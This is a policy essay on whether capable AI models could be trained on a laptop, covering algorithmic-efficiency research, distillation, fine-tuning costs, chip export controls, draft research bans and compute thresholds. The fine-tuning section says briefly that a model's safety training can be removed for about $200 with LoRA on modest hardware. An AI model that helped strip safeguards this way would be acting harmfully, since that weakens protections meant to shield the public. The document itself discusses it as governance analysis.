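With a ninefold improvement each year, training a capable model on a laptop would still become possible at about the start of 2028. But that rate describes companies that train in data centres, often with a stronger model to learn from. Someone starting from scratch on a laptop would have neither. The laptop's compute budget also suits a model of only 2 billion parameters, which would have to store a good part of GPT-4's knowledge.

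### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions had produced the gains. They took a small version of the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and undid its improvements one by one, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, had reduced it about eightfold, compared with the 22,000-fold reduction implied by the historical record.

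To find the missing gains, they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolated that at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute budgets, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gave about a 350-fold gain in efficiency. Balancing model size and training text better gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of a total gain of 3,360-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

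A laptop-year, at 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, is much closer to the upper end of that range, so a laptop would get most of the benefit of the Transformer. But GPT-4 is also a Transformer, so its 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP already reflect that benefit. A laptop owner needs progress made since GPT-4, with a fixed amount of compute.

Growth in training compute accounts for much of the measured historical rate of algorithmic progress. Developers used more compute each year, which increased the efficiency advantage of the Transformer, invented in 2017, over older designs. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger modern models that all use the same methods. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. The owner of one laptop has a fixed amount of compute, and so gains only when someone invents a new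 method that works at small scale.

The result depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures are about five orders of magnitude beyond them. The experiments also left out improvements in training data. Over the last year, capabilities have kept rising without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale does. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might narrow the gap between the two designs.

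Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on many combinations of the two. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take the laptop about six days. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Better text gave a 12-fold gain over the period, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. When they compared the 2019 recipe and text directly with those of 2025, the gain was 1.57-fold a year.

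The oldest recipe in that comparison, GPT-2's, already used a Transformer, so the low rate fits Gundlach's account. But Patel and Han suspect that clean text matters more for small models than for large ones, because small models have little spare capacity for junk text.

The cost of matching GPT-2 gives a similar rate. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold fall in cost between GPT-2 and nanochat might break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from using the chips better and 8-fold from better data. He says he is no expert and that this is a rough check. Leaving out cheaper hardware, the other three factors multiply to a 100-fold fall in seven years, or just under twofold a year.

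With 1.9-fold improvement a year from March 2023, a laptop could complete GPT-4's training in one year by about 2039. With 1.57-fold improvement, the date would be 2046. These dates are probably too late, because both rates leave out most of what developers now do after the initial training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute, although these models need more computing for every answer. A one-off tenfold gain would bring the 2046 date forward by about five years. A model equal to GPT-4 therefore looks more likely to be trainable on a laptop in the 2030s than in the 2020s, but the evidence is too limited to pick a particular year.

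### What distillation leaves out

Distillation is the other reason catch-up rates overstate what someone can do from scratch. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. This is a gain of more than thirtyfold if one counts only DistilBERT's own training, but there is no gain if one includes the compute for BERT, which had to be trained first.

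Leaving out that cost is reasonable for a company that already has the strong model or can buy its outputs. It is also reasonable for forecasting how fast capabilities spread, because strong models exist and people will use them. But a government cannot use the resulting rate to estimate what an isolated person could build without any large model to copy, because somebody with a data centre still has to reach each new capability first.

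Laptop owners can use an open-weight model as a free teacher, but generating the training text is slow. A small mixture-of-experts model that produces 100 tokens a second would write about 3 billion tokens in a year, and the laptop's 2-billion-parameter student needs 46 billion. Generating many texts at once would raise the output considerably, and a student can learn more from each token if it is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word as well as the word the teacher chose. Even so, the owner would spend months making a weaker copy of a model that already runs on the same machine. Distillation on a laptop makes sense mainly for producing a smaller or more specialised model.

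It is unclear how much catch-up progress comes from distillation. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. But some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find fast progress in training, and Epoch AI's author is not convinced that data and distillation can account for all of it.

### Fine-tuning is already practical

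The obstacles to training from scratch mostly disappear when training starts from a finished model. A common method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Suppose one of the model's tables of weights has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million numbers. LoRA adds a correction to it that is the product of two thin tables, one 5,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 5,000. Together they contain 160,000 numbers, about 0.6% as many as the original table.

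Only the added weights need the full 16 bytes of training memory each. For a 27-billion-parameter model, they would take up about 3 GB, and the frozen weights would take up another 13.5 GB when stored at 4 bits each. With short training texts, training can fit on a machine with 32 GB of memory. Training all the weights of the same model would take more than 430 GB.

The compute is modest too. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens, roughly the length of 75 novels, takes 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the 6ND formula, or a little under a day on the laptop. The actual figure is somewhat lower, because the software does not calculate adjustments for the frozen weights. The $200 removal of Llama 2 Chat's safety training was a job of this kind.

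Some kinds of training are still slow on a laptop. Developers teach models to reason by having them attempt a problem many times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. At 25 tokens a second, a laptop takes about 13 minutes to write a 20,000-token attempt, so 10,000 attempts, one after another, would take three months. Fine-tuning on a few million tokens changes how a model behaves more effectively than it adds broad new knowledge. A laptop owner can readily change a model's style, specialty or willingness to answer, but will struggle to make it much more intelligent.

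### The argument from the human brain

All the dates above are based on developers continuing to train models roughly like today's. Byrnes argues that a different kind of AI might need far less compute, citing the human brain as proof that this is possible.

He begins with a 2020 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of Carlsmith's methods is to count the signals that pass between brain cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between these cells, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

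Byrnes favours the low end. He thinks one FLOP per signal is enough, and that a programmer who understood how the brain learns could write the same method efficiently for a chip, without simulating any cells. He compares this to running Super Nintendo games on a computer. Reproducing the console perfectly took a clock a thousand times faster than the console's, but computers of the 1990s could run slightly imperfect versions of the same games. He guesses that the same approach would reduce the computation needed for the brain by a factor of 100, though he admits he gives no justification for that number. He settles on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit, which is close to the peak speed of one RTX 4090. He gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC of 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed, where human-level means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von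 Neumann.

A person becomes a competent engineer in about 20 years, so on this view training such an AI takes only about 20 times as much computation as running it for a year. For present AI systems, Byrnes cites an estimate of several hundred million for the same ratio. If the brain's ratio held for machines, people could train a human-level AI from scratch on hardware that nobody can trace.

By his own numbers, this is less immediate than it sounds. His upper limit of twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 300 times less than GPT-4 took, but still 100 laptop-years, or 24 years on an RTX 4090 at full speed. A couple of dozen gaming cards could do it in a year if they could share the work efficiently, and a regulator would already find that hard to notice. Training on a single laptop would be practical only if the true figure were well below his upper limit, which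 he thinks is likely.

Critics dispute both the quantities and the comparison. The researcher Jacob Cannell argued that training such a system would take about a thousand GPUs because of the memory required. Byrnes had estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 GB of information. He later raised this to 100 GB, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books. No gaming card has 100 GB of memory, though the laptops with the most memory could hold that much. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were also far less optimistic in early 2023. Their median estimate of the computing speed that an AI on a par with humans would need, five years after the first one was demonstrated, was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about the peak speed of 300 H100s.

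Another reply is that evolution did much of the training. If the brain starts life with elaborate learning machinery refined over millions of lifetimes, then counting only 20 years of childhood and study leaves out most of the training, much as counting only a distilled model's own training leaves out that of the model it learned from. Byrnes disagrees because he thinks the inherited part is simple enough for a small team to reproduce by trial and error. Nobody has done so, and neuroscientists have not found the method he believes the brain uses. His main doubt about his own view is that researchers may miss an important principle of the brain's design and make up for it with scale.

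The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has taken a more extreme position, saying he would not be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually fit a general AI onto a home computer from 1995. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* replies that brains are already reasonably efficient and that intelligence uses compute in predictable ways. This is a good reason to doubt that a 1995 computer would be enough, but it is a much weaker objection to Byrnes, whose argument only requires a machine to match the brain's efficiency.

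The brain argument shows that training on modest hardware may be physically possible, but we can't use it to predict when, because such training depends on a discovery that nobody has made. The argument fits with Byrnes's scepticism about current progress. He believes that researchers quickly reach the point where a method has little left to give, and that large jumps in efficiency come from new methods. If he is right, the slow gains measured at small scale would give little warning of such a jump.

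Byrnes also doubts that the cost of training from scratch matters much for governance. Even if only a few closely watched organisations could afford it, he expects their models' weights to leak eventually, and many people could then fine-tune them.

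## Do chip restrictions slow gains in efficiency?

Chip restrictions might slow the search for more efficient training methods, and so delay when laptops can train capable models. Researchers test new methods by training models with them, so more compute lets them run more experiments, as Sastry and colleagues point out. The restrictions could also have the opposite effect, because developers who cannot buy more chips have a strong reason to use the ones they have more efficiently.

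Both effects are probably real, but governments can't rely on chip restrictions to stop efficiency gains. Researchers developed many of today's standard methods with so little compute that no practical restriction would have prevented them, though newer methods have required far more. US export controls on China are the closest thing to a real test, but smuggling, rented foreign chips and distillation have made the results hard to interpret. Some supporters of hardware controls therefore want governments to restrict the research as well as the chips.

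### How much compute new methods take

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of training. Each appears in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models these two build on. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute that went into all the models trained for the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips used.

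The table gives some of his estimates. The last column shows how long the same experiments would take on a laptop that sustains 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, the generous figure used earlier for training times.

| Innovation | Year | What it does | FLOP | Time on the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits rare words into common pieces | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 5 days |
| Transformer | 2017 | Basic design of current language models | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 23 days |
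| Rotary position embedding | 2021 | Tells the model how far apart tokens are | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 8 weeks |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Moves less data in and out of chip memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 year |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Balance model size and training text | 1.1 × 10²³ | 170 years |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | Shrinks the cache a model keeps while it writes | 1.6 × 10²³ | 250 years |
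| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | 610 years |

The inventors of the Transformer used one machine with eight chips, whose combined peak speed was about that of one RTX 4090. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation to develop, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which a short test can confirm. Some of the nine still needed many chips at once. The developers of one technique for spreading a model across machines tested it on hardware about as fast as 480 H100s.

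Barnett then asked whether researchers could still have developed the innovations under a cap on computing resources. They could have developed about half of them with no more total computation than was used to train GPT-2, and also about half with no more than eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A cap on computation tight enough to block half the innovations in the catalogue would have allowed mostly older ones and blocked all eight from 2024. Each of those eight would take the laptop more than four years, and seven would take it more than a century. Among innovations that took a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while the computation that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year. If the growth continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take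 about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and Barnett accepts that caps at those levels may slow progress.

Barnett's figures show how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. But published papers leave out most failed attempts and much of the later testing at large scale, and the catalogue leaves out closed laboratories and everything developers do after pretraining. Barnett also counts all innovations equally, so blocking the Transformer would count the same as blocking a minor refinement.

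### Which methods work at small scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only with a lot of compute. From published results, the paper estimates how much different advances reduced the compute needed for a given performance. The estimated reduction is 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, both of which the paper classes as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances it covers gave much smaller reductions, about 1.7-fold each for rotary position embedding and for layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing through a model in a steady range.

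They also tested five methods on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps the modified and ordinary models took to reach the same error. A gain of 2 means the modified model needed half as many steps, and a gain below 1 means it needed more.

| Method | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
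|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing stored results | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which consults only some of the earlier text | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

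As Sanderson and colleagues expected, the two compute-dependent methods harmed the smaller model and did almost no harm to the larger one. But the combined gain from the "independent" methods fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size, so these methods also depend on scale, helping less in the larger model. The larger model's results are also inconsistent, because both compute-dependent methods finished with a lower error than the ordinary model, which should give a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition. Training lasted only 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of a full run for this kind of model, so some of the gains may reflect a faster start more than a better final result.

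The experiments are weak evidence about frontier models, which are thousands of times larger. They are more relevant to laptop models, which depend on methods that work at small scale. Researchers can find such methods with few chips, so chip restrictions hardly affect this work. Barnett thinks strong caps could push researchers towards innovations that take little compute to develop and are most useful for models that take little compute to train. He has no data on this, but if he is right, a cap meant to slow frontier models could speed up the kind of progress that most weakens hardware controls.

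Gundlach and colleagues are more hopeful about hardware controls. They estimate that most past efficiency gains came from methods that are most useful at large scale, so they argue that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. A laboratory with few chips would get less from a known method, and it might reject a good new one that looks useless in a small test. The Transformer is a partial counterexample to the second point. In the original translation experiments, it beat the best earlier English-to-German system using about a twentieth of the training compute, so its inventors did not need a large cluster to see its promise.

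### What DeepSeek shows

The United States had restricted chip exports to China for two years when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, equivalent to about two months on 2,000 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took eleven times as many, 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, and Sanderson and colleagues rate its performance as similar to V3's or worse.

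DeepSeek's figure is plausible, though some observers doubted it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts V3's training compute at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that by the reported chip-hours gives an average speed per chip of about 30% of an H100's peak, which is normal for a large training run. The chip-hours cover the training of one model but not the research that led to it.

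Scarcity is not needed to explain most of DeepSeek V3's gain in efficiency, though the model is often cited as proof that scarcity makes developers inventive. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and took about a seventh of the training compute. The best-known study of algorithmic progress found a threefold improvement per year, which would predict almost exactly that reduction. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend. OpenAI, which faced no export controls, later trained gpt-oss-120B with about as much compute as V3, roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

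DeepSeek also needed a lot of compute to become efficient. Barnett's catalogue includes five innovations that DeepSeek developed itself and used in V3. The published experiments behind them took about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, nearly a fifth as much as training V3. The other twelve innovations that Barnett lists for V3 came from outside the company, and export controls on chips don't prevent Chinese engineers from reading American papers.

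The controls also had gaps. The H800, Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market, had slower connections between chips, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until the US government tightened the rules in October 2023. Chips last for years, so a company that bought them before a ban can keep training models on them long afterward. DeepSeek's chief executive nevertheless said that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been.

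Chinese developers have since found other ways around the controls. In its policy paper *2028* (May 2026), the American AI company Anthropic blames smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation for keeping Chinese models close to American ones. It cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips and that Alibaba and ByteDance train theirs on American chips in Southeast Asia. Training in Southeast Asia was legal at the time because the controls covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

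Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories also use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, then train their own models on those answers. If so, part of what looks like efficiency is compute that American companies paid for. We therefore can't tell from DeepSeek's record which of the two hypotheses is right. The record does show that a company with a few thousand good chips, free access to published research and perhaps a strong model to copy can come close to the best models.

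### The controls in late 2026

The United States has both loosened and tightened its chip restrictions over the past year. In January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell China the H200, a relative of the H100 with more memory, and began judging applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included independent testing, a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

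On 16 November, the department issued a rule against remote access. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that the rule came amid suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from Southeast Asian data centres, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that will give companies from China and 21 other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters also need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

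The next day, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, without explaining why. Beijing had already refused to let most of them in. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. That is just under Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025. Part of China's chip shortage is therefore now Beijing's choice, made to encourage Chinese companies to buy domestic processors.

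The new rule targets large-scale training and limits research much less. A data centre just under the 750-chip limit could complete a training run like V3's in about five months. It would also compute faster than the hardware Barnett recorded for any innovation in his catalogue.

### Do compute limits hold Chinese laboratories back?

Anthropic argues that better algorithms are no substitute for compute, because finding them takes a lot of compute. On this view, the company with the most chips runs the most experiments, finds the most improvements and applies them on the largest clusters. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also says that executives at leading Chinese laboratories name a shortage of compute as a chief constraint. It puts the American lead at several months or more, and thinks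 closing the loopholes could extend it to one to two years.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones. It also asks for laws against distillation, which would protect its main product. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026 and the best-known critic of the controls, had the opposite interest. He argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Barnett has no chips or models to sell, and he works for an institute that wants much stricter limits on AI than Anthropic does. He still thinks export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because the hardware they already have is probably enough.

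Barnett has the better case on the narrow question of whether Chinese researchers can keep finding efficient methods. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if the median innovation takes 1,000 H100s in 2028, as his trend suggests, the country could run many such projects at once. Chinese executives may well be right that they are short of compute, but they also need it to train large models and serve customers, so their complaints do not show that they lack compute for experiments.

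Anthropic's argument is stronger on the speed of progress at the frontier. A laboratory short of chips will run fewer experiments, do less training and serve fewer customers, and it will gain less from methods that help only at scale. But the argument is hard to test, because Anthropic treats a wide American lead as evidence that the controls work and a narrow one as evidence of loopholes. The rule on remote access offers a partial test. If loopholes keep Chinese laboratories close, the gap should widen as the remote-access loophole closes, unless those laboratories make up for it with smuggling or distillation.

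### Restricting the research itself

Scher and colleagues conclude that limits on chips are not enough to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that caps training compute and also restricts research into better algorithms. They write that if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

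Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, which would give less warning than steady progress. The Transformer was one such jump, worth about two years of ordinary progress by one estimate. They also fear that someone will find an entirely different approach to AI that needs far less compute, which is the possibility Byrnes raises with his argument from the brain.

The draft would restrict four kinds of research:

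- training methods that significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- ways of training across scattered machines outside monitored facilities, or of evading the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

According to the draft's commentary, the list could also grow to include research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. An international body would either prohibit each restricted activity or allow it under monitoring. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or help anyone else do it. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

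To verify compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and track where they were employed. Auditors would work inside high-risk organisations, and whistleblowers could receive asylum and money. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done banned research.

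Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier models. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. The draft would also leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, which is twice the cap that would have allowed half of the innovations Barnett studied. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could be hard to detect.

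A ban could still slow progress even if it didn't catch every violator. DeepSeek took most of V3's catalogued innovations from other people's published work. If nobody could publish, each secret group would have to rediscover the same improvements alone, and would struggle to hire people or raise money. This slowdown is a better argument for the ban than the hope of catching everyone.

Restricting this research would greatly limit free inquiry. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea," and defend this one only as necessary to prevent superintelligence. Their main precedent is American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government sued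 to stop *The Progressive* from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Scher and colleagues also cite the export rules that covered cryptography until 1996, a less encouraging precedent because the government failed to restrict the RSA algorithm.

Tracking researchers and their jobs would also give governments a tool for political control. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. Only readers who already think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon will find this persuasive.

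The scope of the ban is also vague. Words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" leave much to the judgment of the international body, which could also change the definitions. The line between general and applied research is unclear too. "Attention Is All You Need" tested the Transformer on translation, and "Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units" used byte-pair encoding to translate rare words in 2015. Both papers could have passed as applied research, but their methods became standard parts of general-purpose models. A rule broad enough to cover the next advance of this kind would also have to cover much of the research it is meant to exempt.

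AI systems that do research would weaken the ban further, because verifying it depends on keeping track of people. Scher and colleagues want the treaty in place before AI can automate much of its own development, because it could then find more efficient algorithms to make up for limits on hardware. In August 2025, they wrote that existing systems did not obviously seem capable of this. By May 2026, Anthropic was describing frontier models as increasingly doing AI research.

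Inspectors would then have to check what finished models were working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. Large numbers of AI systems doing research would at least need data centres, which inspectors could visit. A coding agent could test new training methods on a laptop, although it would work slowly. Just repeating the experiments behind the Transformer would take the laptop more than three weeks.

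## Can compute thresholds be lowered to keep up?

Governments could keep lowering compute thresholds for some years to cover the same capability as training becomes more efficient, but they could not do so indefinitely. At the rates of progress analysts usually cite, the EU's threshold would have to fall within five to nine years to what one fast laptop can compute in a year. Limits on clusters of chips would cover ordinary offices sooner. Lower thresholds would still miss fine-tuning, distillation and the extra computation a user runs for each answer.

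### Thresholds in law and in proposals

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same figure from October 2023 until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. All three make developers disclose information or test their models, and none forbids a training run because of its size.

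Draft international agreements go further. Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals and found compute thresholds in four, all from 2025. The four are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

| Law or proposal | Training compute | What it triggers |
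|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notifying the European Commission, testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publishing safety information and reporting serious safety incidents |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reporting training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government |
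| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| | 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of models that predate the treaty |
| | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on any training run |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence |
| | 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban |

Three of the proposals also limit clusters. Scher and colleagues would have governments register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a monitored facility. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for clusters of about 100 H100s or more and ban those above about 10,000. Aguirre would set these thresholds at about 1,000 and 100,000.

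The compute thresholds in the strictest and loosest bans on training differ by a factor of a thousand, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and set their threshold slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3 to leave a margin for error and for progress in algorithms.

The fast laptop assumed earlier performs about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a year, so it would still need 16 years to reach even the lowest of these numbers.

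### How fast a threshold would have to fall

Suppose a threshold T₀ is right today, in the sense that no model trained with less compute has some dangerous ability. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of r each year, the threshold after t years has to be

T = T₀ / rᵗ.

If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a compute threshold must fall tenfold every 1/log₁₀(r) years to keep up. The two best-known estimates of r are 3 and 6, which give about 2.1 and 1.3 years. The table applies both rates to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

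| Years later | Threshold at 3-fold a year | Threshold at 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²¹ |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ |

The EU's threshold would drop below one laptop-year of compute after 8.8 years at the slower rate and 5.4 years at the faster one. A ban that starts at 10²⁴ would do so after 6.7 or 4.1 years. If efficiency improves only 1.57-fold to 1.9-fold a year, as small-scale experiments suggest, the EU's threshold would take 15 to 21 years. The schedule therefore depends heavily on an efficiency rate that nobody has measured well.

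The EU has not followed such a schedule. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and threefold progress each year since then would have required lowering the threshold to about 8 × 10²³ FLOP by late 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act lets the Commission amend the number but contains no formula for adjusting it automatically. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues could allow faster changes. The head of its technical body could immediately change a threshold for 30 days if waiting would pose a security risk, and the United States and China would then have to agree to keep the change.

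Scher and colleagues point out that cluster limits have to shrink at the same rate as training thresholds. They chose a limit of 16 H100s because a cluster that size would take about a week to reach their monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where their ban begins. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after 2.1 years 10²³ FLOP would be enough to train a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now, and the same unmonitored cluster could do that in about ten weeks.

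A cluster of 54 RTX 4090 gaming cards would fall under the draft treaty, which covers any cluster with more memory or a higher peak speed than sixteen H100s. The cards have 24 GB each, or 1,296 GB in total, compared with 1,280 GB for the H100s. The number of cards needed to match the H100s' combined peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is less certain. It is about 190 at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per card, but that speed leaves out the card's specialised matrix units, and counting them could lower the number to between 50 and 100.

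The draft counts chips in one place as a cluster even if they are not working together, so a large gaming café could qualify. Eleven MacBooks with 128 GB each would also exceed the memory limit if officials treated a laptop's shared memory as AI memory, although the laptops would be far slower than 16 H100s. The draft leaves the definition of an AI chip to a later annex.

Scher and colleagues meant their limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to leave ordinary people alone. With threefold progress each year, the equivalent limit after three years would be 0.6 of an H100. A memory limit lowered by the same proportion would be 47 GB, which a single 64 GB laptop would exceed. With sixfold progress each year, the limits would fall this far in less than two years.

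### Pressure to raise thresholds

Regulators also have reasons to raise thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. The number grows faster each year, and a regulator would struggle to examine each model carefully even at the current threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶.

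The text of the AI Act arguably requires raising the threshold too. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) point out that the Act concerns models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. They take this to mean that the threshold should change as the most advanced models do. They put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year since 2010.

A threshold that followed the frontier at that rate would rise fourfold a year, while one that followed a fixed ability would fall to a third of its value each year. If both started at the same value, they would be 12 times apart after one year and 144 times apart after two, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes. The rising threshold is used to identify models that may have new abilities, and the falling one to identify new models with an ability already known to be dangerous. Capable models on laptops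 are mostly a problem for the falling threshold.

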